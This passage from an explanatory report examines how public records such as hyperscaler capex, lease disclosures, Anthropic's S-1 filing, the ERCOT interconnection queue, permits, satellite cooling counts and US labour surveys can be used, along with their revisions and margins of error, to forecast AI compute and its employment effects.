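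The companies' guidance, their own forecast of spending, was flatter. By Fitzgerald's count, guidance for 2026 totalled at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so the October guidance left roughly $205–225 billion for the last quarter, little more than they had spent in the third. FactSet, a financial data company, used a wider definition that included finance leases and customer prepayments, and put hyperscaler spending for the year near $800 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

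### Commitments that are not yet debts

Leases that have not begun are easy to miss and may give the longest warning. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, counted $969 billion of future lease payments at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Operating leases accounted for $202 billion, finance leases for $105 billion, and leases that had not begun for $662 billion, up from $231 billion a year earlier. None of the $662 billion was on the companies' balance sheets, though it equalled 113% of their debt as Moody's measures it.

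The companies disclose the totals in the notes to their financial statements, so the amount's absence from their balance sheets does not mean that they were hiding it. David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*, that the amount was "yet to be on the balance sheet" because the companies had not yet received the buildings. Lichtenberg found that Alphabet's total for leases that had not yet begun rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion in one quarter of 2025.

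Meta has a further obligation that may stay off its balance sheet even after the leases begin. It agreed to lease a data-centre campus from a venture for four years from 2029, for about $12.3 billion, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Four years is a short lease for an expensive, specialised site, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site is then worth less than an agreed threshold, Meta must pay the difference, subject to certain conditions. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

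US accounting rules treat the two possible outcomes separately. A company counts rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a probability above 70%. It records a payment under the guarantee only if that payment is probable, and the payment is due only if the company leaves and the site has lost enough value. If Meta had a 60% chance of renewing, that would be too low to count the later rent, and the 40% chance of leaving would be too low to record the guarantee. Meta would record neither cost, even though it would almost certainly have to pay one of them after the first four years unless the site kept its value. In its 2025 annual report, Meta judged payments under the guarantee not probable and recorded no liability.

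For someone forecasting compute, the short length of the lease matters as much as the debt. The lease is good evidence that Meta will want the site in 2029, but weaker evidence that it will want it in 2035. The guarantee makes leaving more expensive, which strengthens the evidence for the later years but doesn't make it conclusive.

Meta's leases that had not yet begun totalled $278.99 billion at the end of June 2026, up about 53% in three months, according to BTW Media's (2026) report on the company's July 10-Q. Meta signed about $68 billion more in July. Its non-cancelable contracts had also risen, to $349.31 billion, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026).

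Reports on the next quarter gave two very different totals. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026) reported that Meta's future spending commitments had risen by $125 billion to $825 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, gave $454.52 billion of AI commitments. The larger figure probably combines leases and contracts, since the two July totals and the $68 billion of new leases add up to $696 billion, close to the $700 billion that the Business Times' figures imply for the previous quarter.

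These totals look large next to quarterly capex partly because they cover many years. The July leases run for 18 to 20 years, so $68 billion comes to less than $4 billion a year. But rent is only part of the cost of a data centre. Moody's expects hyperscalers to spend heavily on chips once they take control of the sites, so a lease signed in 2026 that starts in 2028 suggests more capex in 2028.

### From dollars to compute

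Converting capex into compute takes three assumptions: how much of the spending is for AI, how much of that goes on computing equipment instead of land, buildings and power, and what the equipment costs per H100-equivalent. The calculation is then:

H100-equivalents = capex × AI share × equipment share ÷ price per H100-equivalent

Companies do not report how much of their capital spending goes to AI. Microsoft gave some evidence of the equipment share when it told investors that roughly half of its capital spending in the September 2025 quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene of $31.2 billion and 1.02 million H100-equivalents imply a price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings. If equipment made up 60% of that, it cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. The ranges below are assumptions based on these figures and applied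 to Fitzgerald's $210 billion.

| Assumption | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of capex | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Equipment share of AI spending | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $30,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| H100-equivalents bought | 1.9 million | 5.3 million | 11.0 million |

One quarter's capex could therefore have bought the equivalent of anywhere from two to eleven Abilene campuses. The extremes require all three assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a more plausible range of about 2.6 million to 7.9 million, whose ends still differ by a factor of three. The price contributes more to this uncertainty than either share.

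Growth in compute is easier to estimate than its level, because any share that stays constant cancels out. If capex rises by 84% and the price per H100-equivalent falls by 25%, the compute bought rises by about 145%. If the price instead rises by 10%, the compute bought rises by only 67%. With its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised its capex guidance for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, mainly because it expected components to cost more. The midpoint rose by 8%, but Meta may have planned to buy little or no extra compute.

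The US national accounts provide a rough check on prices. In them, the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes quarterly business investment in computers and peripheral equipment, both in current dollars and adjusted for price changes. If the current-dollar series rises much faster than the adjusted one, higher prices explain part of the increase. Both series include companies outside the big five, but they also include office laptops and leave out data centres that US companies equip abroad. The bureau tries to allow for improvements in quality in its price index, which is difficult when each generation of AI chips differs so much from the last. It also revises its estimates.

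### Capex as a leading indicator

Capex records what managers expected customers to want when they placed the orders, and managers can be wrong.

Capital spending also serves mixed purposes. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Meta (2026) attributed the planned growth in capex to both its Superintelligence Labs and its core business, which is mostly advertising. The core business also uses AI, to improve recommendations and target adverts, but a forecaster interested in the most capable models should not count all of that spending.

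A disappointing capex figure can also be misleading. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, less than the $50.67 billion analysts had expected, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli news report. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft also cut its guidance for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Late deliveries reduce compute in the short term but are not evidence of weaker demand.

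Past trends also become less reliable when companies run short of cash. In a second series, Epoch AI counted only cash purchases, to compare spending with incoming cash. Up to early 2026, the five hyperscalers' capex grew by about 70% a year, while their operating cash grew by 23%. Epoch AI estimated that, if these trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash in about the third quarter of 2026 for the group, in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta.

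Capex exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta sooner than Epoch AI had projected, at least for one quarter. Business Standard reported that Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Meta (2026) reported capex of $34.91 billion against operating cash flow of $32.79 billion. One quarter can be unusual, and Epoch AI had described its dates as simple extrapolations. But further capex growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If interest rates rise or investors lose confidence, capex could fall without any change in what AI systems can do.

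The telecom boom of the late 1990s is the usual example of capital spending overshooting demand. US companies laid vast amounts of fibre-optic cable, partly because many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, which was still very fast but not enough to fill the cables. Many of the companies went bankrupt after 2000. Telecom capex in 1999 was a good signal that network capacity and internet use would grow, but a poor signal of when the investment would become profitable.

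The AI build-out could turn out better or worse than the fibre build-out. Buyers in 2026 reported a shortage of compute, whereas much of the fibre lay unused. But fibre stayed useful for decades while demand caught up, and AI chips may stay useful for only four to six years. Gartner, a market research firm cited by the Business Times, estimated that weak AI revenue could leave companies facing write-downs by 2030 on more than $3.5 trillion spent on AI infrastructure. Write-downs, or impairments, reduce an asset's recorded value, and they would appear in company filings only after the companies had overbuilt.

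Capex is still good evidence that managers believe their own forecasts of demand, because a company that only wanted to look confident could publish an optimistic forecast for far less money. Meta spent more than its operations brought in, and its shares fell 6.1% the day after it reported plans to commit another $125 billion. But the five hyperscalers watch one another and serve some of the same customers, so their spending does not reflect five independent opinions.

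Companies can also report false capital expenditure. In 2002 the telecom company WorldCom disclosed that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary network costs as capital expenditure, which made its profits look higher. Courts later convicted its chief executive and finance chief. The risk of punishment did not prevent the fraud, and WorldCom gave investors wrong figures in its filings for more than a year.

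### Registration statements from AI laboratories

Hyperscalers build much of the compute, but laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use a large part of it. A laboratory that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes its accounts and main commitments. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026 and announced that it had done so (Anthropic, 2026). It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

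OpenAI has no public registration statement. It filed confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not plan to list until the following year. A third laboratory, xAI, belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, but xAI's spending is only part of SpaceX's accounts.

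Anthropic's filing helps to separate compute for research from compute for customers, which is not possible with hyperscaler capex. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculated that at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers and estimated that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and internal use. Research spending is more relevant to forecasting capability, while spending on serving customers is more relevant to forecasting use. Anthropic did not disclose how it divides its computing capacity between research and customers, how much of each type of chip it uses or how many gigawatts it has, so estimating its compute still requires assumptions about prices.

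In the filing, Anthropic also linked its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months in advance. If that lead time holds, its purchases in late 2026 are for the systems and customers it expects in late 2027 or early 2028.

Estimates of Anthropic's future commitments changed several times within weeks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) covers the early figures. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft, with about 80% payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The public filing in October left out the total, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion from the individual deals. An amended filing on 2 November gave about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,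 but has pared gains since* (2026). These figures use different definitions, so the $377 billion difference between the first and last does not show that commitments rose by that amount in five weeks.

The amount due soon is more useful for a short-term forecast. Anthropic owed $69.8 billion of the total within 12 months, nearly four times its annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic may spread the cost of some purchases over several years, but it points to a large increase in compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies a risk, which is that Anthropic has to pay for the capacity even though its customers can leave at any time.

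Anthropic's filing reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, which is easy to misread as a cost of AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became worth more as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss, even though it paid out no cash.

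Forecasters should also avoid adding Anthropic's commitments to hyperscaler capex, because doing so would count some equipment twice. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and own stakes in it. When Google buys equipment to serve Anthropic, the purchase appears in Alphabet's capex, and Anthropic's payments for using that equipment appear among Anthropic's commitments.

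## Power and construction records

Company accounts rarely show where chips are or whether they have electricity. Power and construction records can help show both, but they range from requests that cost little to file to meter readings from running sites. The table ranks them by the commitment each one shows, from weakest to strongest.

| Record | Who files it | How late it appears | Cost of a false or speculative filing |
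|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Developer, through the local utility | Totals about a month later; power may be years away | Low, though Texas now asks some applicants for $50,000 of security per megawatt |
| Signed utility contract | Utility, often in a case before the state regulator | Weeks to months after signing | High if the contract sets minimum payments |
| Air permit | Owner or developer, with a state or local agency | Usually before the equipment runs | Lying is an offence; asking for spare generators costs little |
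| Construction spending | Project owners, in a voluntary Census survey | About a month after the month ends | Low, but owners have little motive to lie |
| Energised capacity | Grid operator or outside analysts | Weeks to months | High, since the equipment has to exist |
| Metered use | Utility, for billing | Monthly, but rarely public for one site | High, since the customer pays for what the meter records |

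### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps an interconnection queue for users that want about 75 MW or more. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators by ERCOT's chief executive, put the queue at about 474 GW in June, roughly 90% of it from data centres. Governor Greg Abbott cited the same total in August. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* gives the state's record peak demand as 91,089 MW, set on 22 July 2026, so the requests total 5.2 times that peak. Some pages still use the previous record of 85,508 MW, from August 2023, which makes the ratio too high.

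ERCOT's large load queue has grown far faster than generation or peak demand in Texas. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that the queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, and that Texas added only about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025. Record peak demand rose by less than 6 GW in three years.

Duplicate requests explain part of the growth. A company that wants one 500 MW campus may ask for power at four possible sites, which adds 2,000 MW to the queue. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* calls the extra requests "phantom" loads. Other requests are speculative and come from developers who have land but no tenant and hope that a place in the queue will attract one.

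Deadlines probably bring requests forward too. ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) shows 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026, while ERCOT was preparing to study large users in batches instead of one at a time. The queue grew by 178 GW in those three months. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributed the latest jump to submissions from a single utility, Oncor. ERCOT told Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, that the demand forecasts that include these requests were wrong because so many data centres had applied prematurely.

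A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, tries to discourage such requests. Applicants must disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, although a duplicate in Ohio could still go unnoticed. To join Batch Zero, the first batch study, they also had to post security of $50,000 per MW, or $25 million for a 500 MW campus. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical capital cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, so the security would be less than 0.2% of the campus's cost of about $15 billion. This could stop a speculator with no backing, but a hyperscaler might gladly post it to keep a second site available.

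About 41% of the requested power passed the screening. Vegas reported that about 205 GW qualified for Batch Zero, 274 GW had no qualifying study, and 20 GW had a study but no computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. These preliminary figures add up to about 498 GW instead of 474 GW, so the proportions are safer to use than the amounts. The number of projects is also unclear, since Vegas's breakdown covers 688, while Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, reported more than 1,800.

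Batch Zero would have been much better evidence than the queue. ERCOT planned to check whether a sample of applicants had equipment orders, land agreements, customer contracts and construction contracts. By April 2027, ERCOT would have told each project how many megawatts it could have in each year from 2028 to 2032. But on 3 August 2026 Abbott ordered regulators to halt new data-centre connections until they had audited every project, and Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reported that ERCOT had postponed the study. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that projects that bring their own power are exempt. The pause therefore gives developers a reason to build off the grid, and the queue does not cover off-grid projects.

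### How much gets built

Texas seems to have no official completion rate for large power users. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent compilation of ERCOT's slides, shows that 9,042 MW had approval to take power in March 2026 and that ERCOT had observed 3,883 MW in operation. It also gives the operating figure as 0.9% of a 439 GW queue. That percentage is too low to use as a completion rate, because most of the requests were less than two years old and there had not been time to build the projects.

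The September 2022 queue, which held 38.1 GW, gives a fairer comparison. The capacity approved by March 2026 equals 24% of that, and the operating capacity 10%. These percentages are rough because some of the approved sites joined the queue later and some of the 2022 projects may yet open. The same percentages of the later 474 GW queue would be between 48 and 112 GW. The upper figure exceeds the state's record demand, which suggests that recent requests are less serious than those of 2022.

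Power plants wait in a separate queue, which is easy to confuse with the queue for large users because the two are almost the same size. At the end of June 2026, the power plant queue held 1,949 requests for 462,785 MW, mostly from solar farms and batteries. DC Hub (2026), a data vendor, claimed that Texas held 39% of queued capacity across US grid operators, then withdrew the figure because it had divided a queue of users by a queue of power plants. Completion rates from one queue also don't apply to the other. Energy Central reported that about 35% of the gas plants proposed to a Texas state fund had been withdrawn, partly for lack of turbines. Those withdrawals are evidence about future electricity supply, and only indirectly about how many data centres will open.

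### Contracts, permits and satellite images

A signed utility contract is better evidence than a request because both sides have something to lose. If a utility must build lines or power plants for one customer, it usually asks the state regulator for permission to recover the cost. This opens a docket, a public case file that may give the size of the site, the start date and the minimum payments, though utilities often black out prices and customers' names. In Texas, anyone can search these files in the Public Utility Commission's online Interchange. A contract shows how much power a customer expects to need, but not which chips it will buy.

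Air permits give more detail about the site. Data centres need them for diesel backup generators and gas turbines, which pollute the air. Epoch AI uses the permit applications to find the number and size of the generators, and often the owner, address and planned number of buildings. Total generator capacity is often close to a site's peak power demand, because owners want to keep the whole site running in a blackout. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup, so their generator capacity would understate their peak demand.

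A forecaster can also miss a data centre's power source by searching permits only in the state where the data centre is located. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), xAI powered its second data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

A permit describes a plan, so Epoch AI compares it with satellite images of what is on the ground. Its analysts count the cooling units outside the buildings and the fans on each unit. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then make an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting, which leaves the power of the computing equipment:

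Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling closely matched the figure derived from a permit. The model estimated 210.5 MW from images showing seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions. At Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

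The model greatly overestimated power at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same figures, so the comparison makes the model look more accurate than it is, much as revised data did for the leading index. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

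Outsiders can repeat some of this work. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025 and estimated 200 MW of cooling. Epoch AI counted 121 in September and also estimated 200 MW. The agreement makes a counting error unlikely, but both could be wrong about how much heat a chiller removes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

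### Construction spending

Money already spent on buildings is harder to inflate than a queue. The Census Bureau estimates this spending every month, but before July 2024 it counted data centres among private offices and published no separate figure for them, according to NAIOP's *Diving Deeper Into Construction Spending*. The separate figure still appears only in the bureau's historical files. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) reports that private office construction rose 39.5% in a year, which a reader could mistake for growing demand for office space. In the detailed figures for August, data-centre construction had risen by 73% and other office construction had fallen by 9.7%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*.

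Data-centre construction rose from an annual rate of $1.64 billion in January 2014 to $105.19 billion in October 2026, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). An annual rate is what a year would total at that month's pace, so the work done in October itself was worth roughly $8.8 billion.

The Census series excludes servers and racks, and the bureau counts power plants and transmission lines in another category. Epoch AI allows about $12 billion of construction per gigawatt of computing power, so $105 billion a year would pay for almost 9 GW a year. This check is rough because Epoch AI's figure includes land and utility works that the Census series probably leaves out, and the Census series includes data centres that have no AI chips.

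Revisions to the series can be large. In March 2026, Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) reported that data center spending first passed office spending in December 2025. In the data that Peck used nine months later, this happened in April 2025. In between, the bureau had revised its seasonally adjusted figures back to January 2019, according to Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure*. The bureau warns that a trend in one category of construction can take up to eight months to establish.

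### From power to chips

The simplest way to estimate the number of chips at a site from its power is to use the power per chip at a known site. Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. At that ratio, Colossus 2's estimated 946 MW would be enough for about 630,000 chips.

Colossus 2 is a good test of the simple conversion from power to chips because SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave chip numbers in its registration statement. Epoch AI matched them to satellite images and found about 110,000 GB200 chips, another 110,000 of the newer GB300, and a later expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. The total is at least 440,000 chips, at no more than about 2.15 kW each, so the conversion overstates the number of chips by up to 43%. It also greatly understates the compute. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s,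 so the site has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

The 946 MW figure is also based mainly on SpaceX's own numbers. The company listed 210, 220 and more than 400 MW of "compute power" for the three groups of chips. Epoch AI took this to mean power for the chips' servers and added 14% for other computing equipment, which raised the total from 830 to 946 MW. It used satellite images as a check, and these showed enough cooling for about 850 MW.

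Confusing a facility's total power with the power used by its computing equipment causes another error. The 946 MW covers computing equipment only, while the 300 MW for Colossus probably includes cooling. Epoch AI assumes that a facility draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment at hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times as much elsewhere. If the 1.4 ratio applies to Colossus, its computing equipment received only 214 MW, or 1.07 kW per chip. The estimate for Colossus 2 would then rise to about 880,000 chips, twice the disclosed minimum.

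Different chips also do different amounts of work with the same power, as Epoch AI's estimates for four large sites show.

| Site | Computing power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.79 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1.18 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.24 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1.21 |

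New Carlisle has the most power, but Colossus 2 has the most compute. New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, gets about a third less compute per kilowatt than Colossus 2. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for compute every seven, so a forecaster who tracks power alone will underestimate compute growth.

### What electricity statistics leave out

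Metered electricity use would show whether the chips are running, but official statistics do not report data centres' use separately. The US Energy Information Administration divides monthly electricity sales among residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers. Most data centres count as commercial, alongside shops and hospitals, and no category separates AI from other computing. Electricity from a site's own turbines may not be recorded as a sale. Texas regulators sent questions about power and water use to 377 data-centre firms, and Jacobs reported that only 28 replied.

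ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts operating sites at the highest consumption ERCOT has observed, so its figure for "energised" capacity in Texas partly measures use. This is closer to real demand than the amount a developer requested, but one busy hour can set the figure.

Forecasters have to rely on estimates of average power use. Epoch AI tracks 96 sites with a total capacity of 19.6 GW, including cooling, and says that such sites typically use 60 to 80% of capacity on average. That would be about 12 to 16 GW. The sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, so if the rest uses power at the same rate, the world total would be about 26 to 34 GW. The 90% confidence interval for the 46% estimate is 30% to 79%, which widens the range for the world total to about 15 to 52 GW.

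### How far ahead the records can warn

The start of construction usually gives at least a year's warning that a data centre will begin operating. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI assumes that a building will start operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless its cooling or power equipment is still missing.

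The warning can also be much shorter. xAI started Colossus 2 with an existing warehouse, and the first chips were probably running by October 2025, eight months after crews began clearing land. Other projects stall, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI still expects that site to become the largest it tracks, with 2,263 MW in 2028 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

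Site records are especially useful for checking a company's claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling there and expected the site to reach 1 GW in May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By mid-June, Epoch AI put the computing equipment at 946 MW, which would exceed 1 GW with cooling included. Musk's announcement was therefore several months early, while Epoch AI's satellite-based forecast was at most slightly early.

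These records are much weaker evidence of what the chips will do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) notes that data centres divide their capacity among research, training and serving users, and the buildings look the same from above in each case. Thermal images can show that a site is giving off heat, which makes idle chips less likely, but not what the chips are computing. The company using a site can also change. xAI built Colossus, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user, and Anthropic also uses part of Colossus 2. Someone who had correctly estimated the compute at both sites would still have been wrong to count all of it towards xAI's future models.

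## Government labour statistics

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI is changing employment needs labour statistics. Five official US surveys are relevant. They differ in whom they cover, how soon the results appear and how small a change they can detect.

### What the surveys measure

The monthly jobs report combines two surveys. For the household survey, officially the Current Population Survey, interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask about the week that includes the 12th of the month. A person without a job generally counts as unemployed only if they looked for work in the previous four weeks. Interviewers also record age, education and occupation, so a forecaster can use the survey to follow a group such as young programmers.

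For the payroll survey, about 121,000 businesses and public agencies report how many people they paid. The survey is the better guide to total employment, but it has no information on workers' ages or occupations. If a bank replaces ten junior analysts with ten electricians, its payroll count stays the same.

In the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, employers report their vacancies on the last business day of the month, and their hires, resignations and layoffs during the month. An effect of AI could appear early in hires, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. Vacancies are harder to interpret. In April 2026, they rose by 731,000 while the hiring rate (hires as a share of employment) fell from 3.5% to 3.2%, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. Generative AI may itself have made vacancies less informative. *Canaries in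 the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research suggesting that the technology leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

The occupational wage survey is the most detailed, with estimates for about 830 occupations, but the slowest to reflect change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of responses and publishes each May's estimates the following spring, so if demand for translators collapsed within a year, the published figure would fall only gradually.

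Norway's labour data are both detailed and timely because every employer reports every employee to the state each month, including occupation and pay. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses the resulting register, which holds about 3.1 million job records a month and leaves out only self-employment and informal work.

| Series | What it measures | Approximate coverage | Delay | Main weakness for questions about AI |
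|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | Employment, unemployment, age, education and occupation | 60,000 households | Three weeks after the survey week | Few people in any one age group and occupation |
| Payroll survey | Jobs, hours and pay by industry | 121,000 employers | Three weeks, then revisions | No ages or occupations |
| Openings and layoffs survey | Vacancies, hires, resignations and layoffs | 21,000 workplaces | Five weeks after the month ends | Low response; no occupations |
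| Occupational wage survey | Jobs and pay by occupation | 1.1 million workplaces over three years | Nearly a year | Slow to register sudden changes |
| Census Bureau survey on AI use | Share of firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 1.2 million firms, in rotating groups | A few weeks | Light and heavy users count the same |
| Norway's employer register | Jobs and pay by occupation and age | All formal jobs except self-employment | A few months | Employers may reclassify jobs as the work changes |

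### A reworded question

Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, so a furniture maker whose marketing staff wrote adverts with a chatbot could reasonably answer no. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the measured share of firms using AI rose almost at once from about 10% to about 18%. By July 2026 it was 22%.

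A chart that joins the two versions shows AI use more than doubling in under a year. Only the rise from 18% to 22% reflects a change in what firms did. That rise is about half a percentage point a month, a third of the rate in the joined series.

A forecaster who needs one long series could divide the newer figures by 1.8, the ratio at the changeover, which turns July's 22% into about 12% on the old wording. This assumes a constant ratio, which can't hold forever because it would cap the old measure at 56%. It is safer to treat the two versions as separate series and forecast only the newer one.

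The survey also measures the share of firms using AI, so a firm with five staff counts as much as one with 50,000. A rise of four percentage points could therefore involve many workers or very few. Carollo and colleagues describe adoption as growing rapidly, but add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### How small a change the household survey can detect

Sampling error limits what the household survey can show about small groups. Take an illustrative group of 1,500 respondents with 6% unemployment, compared across two periods. Interviewers sample households in clusters, and statisticians weight the answers, so the results are less precise than those of a simple random sample. The design effect, D, is the factor by which this raises the variance, and here it is 1.5. With n respondents and an unemployment rate of p, the 90% margin of error for the change is:

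margin = 1.645 × √(2 × D × p(1 − p) / n)

= 1.645 × √(2 × 1.5 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,500) ≈ 0.017

The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, so a true rise from 6% to 7% would produce a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 4,600 respondents in each period.

Many of the groups that matter for AI are far smaller than 1,500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the household survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. The margin for a percentage change in the number of these developers is roughly 1.645 × √(2D / n). With 36 respondents and the same design effect, it is 47%, so the estimated number would have to change by almost half between two months before a forecaster could be fairly confident that the real number had changed.

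Averaging over a year helps less than one might expect, because households stay in the survey for four months at a time. A year of data contains only about 3.4 times as many different households as one month. If repeat interviews add no new information, the margin of error for comparing two years is still about 26%, so the household survey can't reliably show whether the number of young software developers has fallen by 20%.

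### Response rates, revisions and gaps

Response rates to the surveys have fallen. About nine in ten sampled households answered the household survey in the early 2010s, but fewer than seven in ten did by 2025. The response rate for the openings survey has dropped to about a third. Smaller samples widen the margins of error above, and weighting can't fully correct for non-response if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Young workers who move often are hard to reach, and they are central to the debate about AI.

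Payroll figures pose a different problem because they change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each month's figure twice as late reports arrive. Once a year it also replaces its March estimate with a nearly complete count from employers' unemployment-insurance records, a step called benchmarking. Between benchmarks it has to model employment at firms too new to be in the sample, so a wave of small AI start-ups, or of closures among the firms they displace, could go uncounted for a year or more.

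The benchmark revision published in February 2026 lowered the payroll total for March 2025 by 898,000 jobs, or about 0.6%. In the same release, the bureau cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

Monthly payroll growth in 2025 fails Moore and Shiskin's revision test, which sets a limit of 1 on the ratio of revisions to trend. Since 2003, the bureau's first and third estimates for a month have typically differed by about 50,000 jobs. Payrolls grew by 181,000 in 2025, or about 15,000 a month, so the ratio is 3.3. A forecaster can still use benchmarked totals to compare whole years, but in a slow year a single month's change provides almost no evidence about AI.

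The unemployment rate would do better on this test, because the bureau hardly revises it except to update the seasonal adjustment. A stable figure can still be wrong, however, and these revisions do not remove the sampling error in the rate for a small group.

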